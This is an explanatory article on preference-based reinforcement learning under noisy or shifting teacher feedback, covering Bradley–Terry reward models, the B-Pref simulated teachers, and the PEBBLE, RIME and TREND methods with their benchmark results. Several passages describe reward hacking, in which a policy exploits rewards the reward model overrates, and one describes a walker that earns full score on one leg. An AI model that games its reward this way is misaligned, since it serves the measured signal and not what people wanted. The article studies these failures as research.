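# How Reliable Reinforcement Learning Is When Its Feedback Is Noisy or Changes

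## How agents learn from feedback and how that feedback goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a language model, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (a torque on each joint). The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode or a segment of one, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Language models are a simpler case, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action.

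Reinforcement learning needs a written definition of the reward, which is easy to provide for a game with a score. Nobody has a good formula for scrambling an egg or giving helpful advice, and a rough formula tends to leave loopholes that the agent learns to exploit. Many systems therefore learn the reward from feedback, in which a teacher (a person, a script or another model) judges the agent's behaviour. But teachers make mistakes, and their standards change. Some training runs reach full performance with a quarter of the judgments wrong, while others collapse at the same error rate, so the number of mistakes is a poor predictor of the damage.

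### The training loop

Many current designs descend from the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which three processes run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment, and its behaviour is recorded. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recordings and, for each pair, picks the better clip, rates them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the policy trains on its output as if it were the real reward. The policy's new behaviour then provides new clips for the person to compare.

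Using a reward model saves labour. Contractors in that study judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, while the reward model scored every step. However, the reward model also generalises from wrong labels to behaviour that nobody has judged.

Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how picks arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ for the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B. The chance that the teacher prefers A is then

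$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A}+e^{\hat R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}$$

Equal returns give 50%, and the chance climbs along a logistic curve towards 100% as A's advantage grows. Only the difference enters, so comparisons can never pin down the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

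$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and one half for a tie. A confident prediction that contradicts the label produces a large loss, because $-\log P$ grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero.

People may not judge behaviour by its summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret (roughly, how far behaviour fell short of the best available) predict human choices better than differences in summed reward. A reward model that assumes people compare summed rewards can therefore misinterpret even labels that contain no mistakes.

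Reward models can also learn from feedback other than comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) converts other types into targets for the same sort of reward model. A rating from 1 to 10 becomes a number for the model to predict, with squared error as the loss. A demonstration becomes a comparison in which the demonstrated behaviour is preferred to random behaviour. When the teacher suggests a better action or a better stretch of behaviour, the suggestion becomes a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. Demonstrations and suggested actions can also train the policy to copy them directly, without a reward model. A language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, can replace the teacher as the source of labels without changing the rest of the loop. Verifiers mark a language model's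 answers right or wrong, and the policy usually receives these marks directly as reward.

### One pair of clips, labelled badly

Suppose clip A's true return is 1 higher than clip B's, and the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The teacher then prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Given thousands of labels on pairs like this one, the reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals the share of pairs in which the teacher picked the better clip. The difference in return it learns is therefore the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.731/0.269) = 1$, which matches the true difference.

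*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) models a teacher who flips some answers at random as a mixture: the correct preference times the chance of no flip, plus the opposite preference times the chance of a flip. If the teacher flips 20% of the answers, the result is $0.731 \times 0.8 + 0.269 \times 0.2$, or about 64%, and the fitted gap drops to about 0.57.

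| Share of answers the teacher flips | Share of labels that favour A | Fitted gap (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 45% | −0.19 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap between them shrinks. This often matters little, because training code commonly rescales the learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues did. The shrinkage is not quite uniform, though. For a pair considered on its own, a true gap of 3 comes out at about 1.22, and no gap can come out above 1.39. The larger problem is that the majority for A is smaller, so telling it apart from a coin toss with the same confidence takes roughly three times as many comparisons.

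A designer who knows the flip rate can build it into the predicted probability and recover the original gap. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this in 2017 when they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate even when the choice is obvious. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to about 5% wrong labels on clear pairs. Later descriptions, including the one by Metz and colleagues, give the mislabelling rate as 10%, twice as high.

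At a 60% flip rate, the fitted gap is negative, so more data increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. A teacher is unlikely to flip 60% of all pairs unless they misread the instructions, but they could easily flip 60% of one kind, for instance by mistaking fast, flailing movement for progress. Suppose such pairs make up a tenth of the data and the teacher answers the rest without flips. The agent then learns to flail even though the overall flip rate is only 6%, less than a third of the random flipper's 20%.

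### Random flips, patterned errors and shifts

Randomly flipped labels seem to be the least harmful kind of bad feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with no further corruption. Because many pairs were close, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the noiseless order. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit, though the theory guarantees that trend for noisy labels only at larger numbers of comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 0.804 with 25% random labels to 0.722 with 75%, then dropped to 0.532, about chance, when every label was random.

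Policies can be more sensitive to label errors than reward models. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains agents directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The algorithm starts several trajectories from the same state and credits each action according to how often what follows it beats what follows in the other trajectories. Flipping labels independently at rate $e$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2e$, so a 25% rate halves the signal but leaves the noise in each label unchanged. At that rate, the final return on LunarLander, a simulated game about landing a craft on a pad, fell from 262 with clean labels to 70. When Yu kept the flip rate at about 25% but concentrated the errors on pairs with nearly equal outcomes, the return was 258.

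That contrast shows why it matters where errors fall. A teacher who confuses only similar clips does little harm, because preferring the slightly worse one teaches the agent almost nothing false, and clear comparisons remain nearly as informative. Much of the literature treats this as the realistic case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who mislabel similar-scoring answers more often, citing psychological work on cognitive bottlenecks. Li and colleagues use a more general model, in which a label is flipped with probability $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, which may depend on the two trajectories. If $N$ is constant, the flips are random. Otherwise the noise is feature-dependent, and it can be as benign as confusion between near-ties or as harmful as the errors in the flailing example.

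Even the collapse on LunarLander was partly due to the algorithm. Yu also trained a version with a learned baseline, which subtracts the outcome predicted from the states alone to give a cleaner measure of the action's effect. This version reached 259 under the same independent flips.

Shifts in the teacher or the environment can ruin training even when every label is correct. A new annotator may apply different standards, or the same person may want something else later the same day, so that old labels conflict with new ones. The environment may also change, so that a reward model fitted on one floor surface or map has to score states that were absent from its training data.

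The policy's own behaviour can also shift, and it does in every successful run, because the point of training is to produce new behaviour. Liu and colleagues stress that accurate predictions on the original comparisons do not guarantee accurate predictions on the responses an optimised policy will produce. Optimisation makes this problem worse because it favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. The result is reward hacking, which is a high predicted reward with no matching gain in what people wanted.

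Yu found this mismatch with a language model as the teacher. The task was LunarLander with the added requirement of finishing on the left half of the pad. Before training, the teacher picked the left-hand landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs, but every episode of all five runs then ended in a crash. An untrained policy hardly ever lands, so the teacher was mostly comparing crashes, and the written descriptions it received left out velocities and leg contact. With those details added, the agent learned to favour the left side in all five runs, but it landed in only 27% of episodes, against 92% with error-free comparisons. The teacher still did no better than chance on crashes of nearly equal quality.

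### What a robustness test needs

Researchers can only show that training worked despite bad feedback if they know what good feedback would have been. Most tests therefore use a task that already has a reward, hide that reward from the agent, and have a scripted teacher compute its answers from it. The trained policy is then scored by its return under the hidden reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made this a standard procedure with a benchmark of simulated teachers that make various human-like errors.

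Experiments need to control how they corrupt feedback, which in practice means changing one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues alter a single trait of the teacher per experiment. Yu holds the flip rate near 25% and varies only where the flips occur. If the flip rates differed, the gap between 70 and 258 could just as well reflect the number of errors. Metz and colleagues instead add noise to the underlying reward before deriving the feedback from it. This makes comparisons go wrong mainly between segments of similar quality and gives the other feedback types a comparable amount of noise.

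A clean baseline matters because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Yu's basic method reached a return of 1,481 with perfect comparisons, while PPO, a standard training algorithm, reached 4,488 with direct access to the true reward. Someone who saw only a noisy run and the PPO figure would blame noise for a gap that exists even without noise. It helps to compare a noisy run with both the same algorithm trained on error-free labels and ordinary training on the true reward. Lee and colleagues divide an agent's return by the return from ordinary training, so a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

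Reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different returns, and noise widens the spread. The collapsed return of 70 on LunarLander is an average over ten seeds, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 79. A single run could have landed far from that average, and even two or three would have given a poor estimate of it. Lee and colleagues also use ten runs, and Metz and colleagues use five.

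Scripted teachers add precision, but they make only the kinds of errors their programmers thought of. Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps none of their simulated teachers matches a real person.

### Accuracy of the reward model, return of the policy

A test that takes less computation is to check how many held-out pairs the reward model orders correctly, without involving the policy. This accuracy measures predictions on a fixed set of pairs, whereas the return measures the policy's behaviour after long training to optimise those predictions.

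A reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the performance of the policy trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlates with how far the trained policy falls short, but that policies trained on similarly accurate reward models fell short by quite different amounts. Differences between reward models can also mostly disappear after training. In one comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the language models trained on them with PPO all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest of those results came from training on the lowest-scoring reward model.

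Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. The reward model needs to separate the answers that the policy is likely to give. If it gives them all nearly the same score, the training signal is weak, even if the ranking is correct. They built an extreme case by shrinking the differences between answers in the reference reward while keeping their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but it raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly, with all rewards normalised to a common scale. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because less accurate reward models stop helping sooner and can lead to reward hacking.

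Errors in the reward can even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a case with one best answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true reward makes the mediocre answer even more likely, and progress stalls. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 moves the policy directly towards the best one. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy measure to ignore errors that looked harmless usually improved the correlation, but not above 0.4.

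## B-Pref: testing agents on simulated teachers that err

Until 2021, researchers who tested preference-based reinforcement learning with a scripted teacher usually made the teacher perfect, so it always picked the clip with the higher true return. Lee and colleagues objected that people make mistakes, see some pairs as equal and may focus on the end of a clip. Their benchmark, B-Pref, has one perfect scripted teacher and five others that each differ from it in one way.

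### How the teachers choose a label

All six teachers run the same program, SimTeacher, with different settings. It takes two clips, A and B, with the true reward at every step, and goes through four stages:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a skip threshold, the teacher discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, the teacher calls the clips equal.
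3. Otherwise the teacher picks a clip at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reverses that pick.

The third stage uses the Bradley–Terry model with two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_A-G_B)}}, \qquad G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The parameter $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher picks the clip with the higher $G$. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, it always picks the one with the higher $G$. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps less weight.

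Suppose clip A has rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and clip B has rewards of 0, 0 and 1.8. The totals are 2 and 1.8, so A is slightly better.

| Teacher | Setting that differs from the Oracle's | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None ($\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$, both thresholds 0) | A |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | A, 55% of the time |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | A, 90% of the time |
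| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | A, or no answer if the threshold is above 2 |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | A, or a tie if the threshold is above 0.2 |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | B |

The Myopic teacher multiplies the three rewards by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so A's total becomes 1.71 and B's stays at 1.8. The effect is stronger on longer clips. In a 50-step clip, the length B-Pref uses for walking robots, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

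Reward scales differ between tasks, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one and lax in another. Lee and colleagues therefore set the thresholds at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of the same length. In the example, the Equal teacher starts calling a tie once the policy averages more than 2 per clip. The Skip teacher discards the pair only once the average passes 20, when both clips show behaviour far worse than the agent's current standard.

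B-Pref does not rescale $\beta$, so Stoc's error rate depends on the size of a task's rewards, while Mistake's is 10% on every task. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, Stoc would pick A 88% of the time instead of 55%.

The two teachers also err on different pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that uses both, points out that Stoc errs mainly on close comparisons, while Mistake corrupts easy and hard ones alike and so produces labels that no reward function can explain. The Bradley–Terry loss assumes the kind of errors that Stoc makes.

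### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these teachers. One, PrefPPO, is Christiano and colleagues' 2017 training loop with PPO updating the policy. PPO is on-policy: it learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced, then discards it. The agent therefore never trains on old rewards after the reward model changes, but it needs a lot of fresh experience.

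PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) learns more from each step because it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Each update to the reward model makes the stored rewards outdated, so PEBBLE then recomputes all of them.

PEBBLE also changes how training starts. An untrained robot moves at random, and comparing two clips of random movement tells the reward model very little. For the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE therefore ignores the task and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

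$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log \lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those the agent has already visited. The teacher then has varied behaviour to compare. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, recomputing the stored rewards improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further. With the same number of comparisons from a perfect teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks.

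For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO an exploration phase too. Both methods trained three reward models and queried the teacher about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

### Tasks and scores

B-Pref has four simulated tasks. Walker-walk, with a two-legged robot, and Quadruped-walk, with a four-legged one, come from the DeepMind Control Suite. Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-world, and in them a robot arm must press a button or sweep an object into a hole. PEBBLE received up to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and up to 20,000 on the arm tasks. It would be hard to collect 20,000 comparisons from a person. When Lee, Smith and Abbeel acted as teachers, they needed up to an hour for at most 200 comparisons, so 20,000 could take 100 hours at that pace.

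The score is the normalised return for walking and the success rate for the arm. Lee and colleagues summarise ten runs by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This prevents one lucky run from inflating a result, but two failed runs out of ten would also barely change it, so it hides the occasional failures that noisy feedback might cause. The appendix also gives ordinary means and medians.

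### Wrong labels hurt, and ties sometimes help

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with the widest margins on the robot arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, which never prefer the worse clip, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On Quadruped-walk, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the Oracle.

Lee and colleagues present these results as plots. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports exact figures from a rerun of both methods with B-Pref's code and ten seeds. Its scores are averages over all of training, so slow learning lowers them. Some of its teachers also differ from the originals, according to an earlier version of the work, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald,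 2022). The Skip teacher discards a random 10% of pairs, and the Equal teacher calls a tie only when the gap is below 0.5% of the recent average return.

| Task and number of comparisons | Method | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | PrefPPO | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
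| Quadruped-walk, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| | PrefPPO | 1.1 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. When one label in ten was wrong, PEBBLE lost about 40% of its score on Quadruped-walk and half on Sweep Into, but only a tenth on Walker-walk. PrefPPO barely learned Button Press from any teacher, even the Oracle, so errors could not lower its score much. Its similar scores across teachers are therefore not evidence of robustness.

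More labels did not make up for the wrong ones. On Quadruped-walk, going from 50 to 2,000 comparisons raised PEBBLE's score from 0.38 to 0.94 with the Oracle teacher, but only from 0.40 to 0.55 with the Mistake teacher, which flips a tenth of the labels. PEBBLE scored 0.56 with only 500 clean labels, so the flips left it no better off with four times as many. The statistics of random flips suggest a much smaller effect. A 10% flip rate shrinks the signal by a fifth, and about 1.6 times as many comparisons should restore the same confidence. Perhaps the reward model, a large network fitted to few labels, memorises the wrong ones, and the policy then exploits the resulting errors. Neither B-Pref nor the rerun tests that explanation.

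Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing as a simple remedy, replacing labels of 1 with 0.95 and labels of 0 with 0.05. It made almost no difference to PEBBLE on Walker-walk with the Mistake teacher. They say this follows Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 method built the chance of error into the reward model's prediction, which limits the loss from any one wrong label. Smoothing doesn't limit that loss, so the result is little evidence about how well the 2017 method works. Other researchers later tried to filter out suspect labels instead.

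The 2024 rerun also tested its own remedy, which trains part of the reward model to predict the state that follows each action. This training needs no labels, so the reward model can learn from everything the agent has done. On Quadruped-walk with 2,000 comparisons, the two versions of the method raised PEBBLE's score with Stoc from 0.56 to 0.96 and 1.0, slightly above what plain PEBBLE achieved with perfect labels. With Mistake, one version raised the score from 0.55 to 0.70 and the other lowered it to 0.47. Learning to predict the robot's movement seems to compensate much more for unreliable answers on close pairs than for wrong answers on obvious ones.

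Ties probably have an advantage over the Oracle's labels because those labels, though never wrong, overstate small differences. In the example pair, A leads by only 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry model would predict a 55% preference for A. The Oracle's label pushes the prediction towards 100%, while a tie pulls it towards 50%, which is much closer to 55%.

The rerun supports the finding for ties, since PEBBLE did better with Equal than with the Oracle on Quadruped-walk at all six budgets from 50 to 2,000 comparisons. The rerun's rise from 0.94 to 1.0 with Skip is probably chance, because it discarded a tenth of the labels at random, which should not help. B-Pref's own Skip teacher could plausibly help, because it discards pairs in which both clips are poor.

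### What the simulated teachers leave out

Real people have several flaws at once. SimTeacher can simulate such combinations because all its parameters can vary together, but Lee and colleagues did not test any.

B-Pref has no parameter for some flaws in human feedback. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from a perfect script. They suggested that the difference might come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or uneven labelling rates that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. B-Pref covers only mistakes. Its teachers are also never misled by a visible feature such as flailing limbs, a gap that Li and colleagues later addressed with feature-dependent noise.

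The reward that B-Pref treats as the truth may also fail to capture what people want. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that a Walker trained on the Control Suite's own reward could reach the maximum score while walking on one leg, which B-Pref would count as a complete success. They taught it to use both legs with 200 comparisons of their own.

B-Pref uses dense rewards, which reflect progress at nearly every step. If the only reward came at the end of a task, most clips would earn nothing, and an Oracle that could not call a tie would have to label pairs of those clips arbitrarily.

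Finally, the agents' task is easier because they receive exact measurements of the robot and its surroundings instead of camera images. In the 2024 rerun, with perfect labels, switching to images lowered PEBBLE's score from 0.85 to 0.11 on Walker-walk with 1,000 comparisons and from 0.72 to 0.33 on Button Press with 20,000. On both tasks, this lowered the score more than any of the erring teachers did.

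### Later uses of the teachers

Researchers now often vary the error rate instead of using B-Pref's single value of 10%. *Residual Reward Models* uses 10% and 15%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests rates from 0 to 20% and replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a reward for behaviour that resembles the whole set of preferred clips. The method's returns stayed stable over that range, while some competing methods lost up to 73% on some datasets.

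Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted the five imperfect teachers to label single clips good or bad instead of comparing pairs. They simulated 30 users, who each give different weights to three qualities of movement, such as steady posture and energy efficiency. A user calls a clip good if its weighted score, between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5. Mistake still flips the label, Equal gives clips near the cut-off a label halfway between good and bad, and Skip deletes labels at random. They assigned each label one of the five kinds of error at random, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The milder setting alters 16% of the labels and the harsher one 28%.

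B-Pref's Stoc teacher errs mainly on close calls, but in this adaptation it errs often on every clip. Kim and colleagues keep $\beta=1$ in the milder setting, but no score can be more than 0.5 away from the cut-off. A user with this error therefore calls even a flawless clip good only 62% of the time.

Their own method groups users with similar tastes and trains one reward model per group, so that the users' errors partly cancel out. With clean labels, using three or five groups satisfied users better than using one shared model or a separate model for each user, in all four simulated robots. This advantage largely persisted at both noise levels.

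## RIME: filtering wrong comparisons, and where the filter fails

PEBBLE's performance already drops when 10% of its labels are wrong, and it falls quickly as the error rate rises. On Walker-walk, where the best possible return is 1,000, its return with 500 comparisons fell from 749 at a 10% error rate to 490 at 20% and 230 at 30%. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured this decline in *RIME* and extended PEBBLE with a filter that checks each label against the reward model's prediction, then ignores or reverses labels that look wrong. The resulting method, also called RIME, more than doubled the Walker-walk return at a 30% error rate. But those errors were random flips, and RIME was much less reliable when Li and colleagues tested it with errors that follow a pattern.

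### How RIME decides which labels to use

For each labelled pair, RIME computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A label that names one clip as better puts all its probability on that clip, so the divergence reduces to

$$D = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the clip the teacher chose. If the reward model gives that clip 90%, $D$ is 0.11. An undecided reward model gives 0.69, and one that puts only 10% on the teacher's choice gives 2.30. For labels like these, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss that the reward model is trained to reduce.

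The filter relies on an observation from earlier research that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Until the network memorises them, wrong labels should have unusually large losses. The difficulty is choosing how large a loss must be for the filter to treat a label as wrong.

Cheng and colleagues derive the line as follows. Suppose no correct label has a divergence above some value $\rho$. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ on every correctly labelled pair, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. If the teacher had flipped the label on such a pair, its divergence would be at least

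$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, correct labels have divergences below 0.5 and flipped ones have divergences of at least 0.93, so any threshold in between separates them perfectly. The gap closes at $\rho=\ln 2$, about 0.69, and the two ranges overlap for larger $\rho$. With $\rho=1$, a flipped label can have a divergence as low as 0.46. Since a prediction that gives both clips equal probability has a divergence of 0.69, the derivation guarantees a clean separation only when the reward model already gives the right clip a higher probability in every correctly labelled pair.

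Nobody knows the true $\rho$ during training. RIME substitutes the largest divergence among the labels it used in the previous update, and adds some slack:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t\, s$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the derivation, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The slack is needed because the policy keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, on which even correct labels can have large losses. Its weight $\beta_t$ falls steadily from 3 to 1, so the filter becomes stricter during training. RIME uses a label unchanged if its divergence is below this threshold. Before the first update, RIME sets $\rho$ to infinity, so every label passes, including wrong ones.

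RIME also has a fixed upper threshold of $3\ln 10$, about 6.9. A label exceeds it only if the reward model gives the teacher's choice a probability below one in a thousand. RIME reverses these labels and trains on the reversed versions. It leaves out labels that fall between the two thresholds.

The filtering depends on a reasonable reward model, which is hard to get when the first labels arrive. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start by training it during PEBBLE's exploration phase to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This also eases the switch to the learned reward. PEBBLE keeps the policy from exploration but resets the network that estimates future returns, then retrains it using a reward model fitted to a few noisy labels. With 30% of labels wrong, performance on Walker and Quadruped visibly dropped at the switch. RIME keeps the policy, the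 return estimates and the reward model, which made the drop smaller and the recovery faster.

### What RIME gained over PEBBLE

The fairest comparison keeps the number of labels constant and raises the share that are randomly flipped. Each figure below is a mean over five runs. The figures are returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates for Button Press and for Hammer, in which the robot arm hammers in a screw.

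| Task and number of comparisons | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

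At 20% errors, RIME was well ahead on every task. At 30% it had no lead on Quadruped and did worse than PEBBLE on Hammer. With twice as many labels, RIME's return at 30% errors rose a good deal, to 741 on Walker and 301 on Quadruped, while PEBBLE reached 431 and 165. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the number of labels once the error rate reached 20%, so the averages from those experiments make both methods look better at high error rates than they would with a fixed number of labels. On a fifth task, Cheetah-run, RIME's average in those experiments was no higher than PEBBLE's (602 versus 605).

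The filter does little harm when there are no wrong comparisons to remove. With a perfect teacher, RIME matched or slightly beat PEBBLE on all four tasks in the table.

Cheng and colleagues showed how much RIME's filter depends on its reward model by removing parts of the method. On Walker with 10% errors, using the filter without the warm start lowered the return to 688, below plain PEBBLE's 749. The filter's threshold also has to change during training. On Walker with 30% errors, five fixed thresholds gave returns from 98 to 468, compared with 741 for the changing threshold, and four of the five did worse than PEBBLE, which reached 431 with no filter.

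The RIME paper also tested simpler remedies with 30% of the comparisons wrong. Label smoothing again made little difference. Dropping up to 30% of the pairs, starting with those with the largest losses, did much better and nearly matched RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, though not on Walker or Hammer. That method had an advantage because its drop rate was equal to the true error rate, which a designer would not normally know.

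RIME failed on Cheetah when 40% of labels were randomly flipped, and on Walker at 45%. Using ten times as many labels raised the Walker return at 45% only from 164 to 313. Surprisingly, RIME still worked with human labels that had an error rate of nearly 40%. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They labelled clips from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order, without knowing which method each clip came from. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. An "error" here means a disagreement with a reward function that experts wrote by hand, so some errors may have been differences of opinion about what a good backflip looks like. Others were probably on clips that were hard to tell apart, where mistakes do less harm.

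### Three other remedies

RIME filters labels with a reward model and then trains that same model on the labels it keeps, so a filtering mistake can reinforce itself. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to break that loop with three reward models that start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of pairs on which its loss is smallest, and the next model in a circle trains on them. On Hammer with 40% random flips, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, compared with 60% before selection. Out of every 100 pairs, the selection kept about 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong. When each model trained on its own selection instead, the robot succeeded less often, though still more often than with PEBBLE.

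TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to copy them, then keeps training on them along with the learned reward. With 40% of comparisons flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on Button Press, Hammer and a drawer-opening task. Much of this success came from the demonstrations. On Button Press, exchanging pairs raised the success rate from zero to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. The exchange also mattered, since PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND when Huang and colleagues gave them the same demonstrations.

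Huang and colleagues also replaced the script with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which mislabelled 36.4% of the pairs on the drawer task. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time on that task, compared with roughly 40% for an existing method with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, TREND struggled too, because the error rate reached 50%, where labels are no better than chance and a filter has no information to recover.

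Another approach is to get more out of each answer. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which builds a ranked list of clips from the teacher's answers. LiRE has the teacher compare a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the clip's place. The list implies an order for every pair of clips, so each answer yields about 11 training pairs. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards themselves, which widens the reward gaps between good clips.

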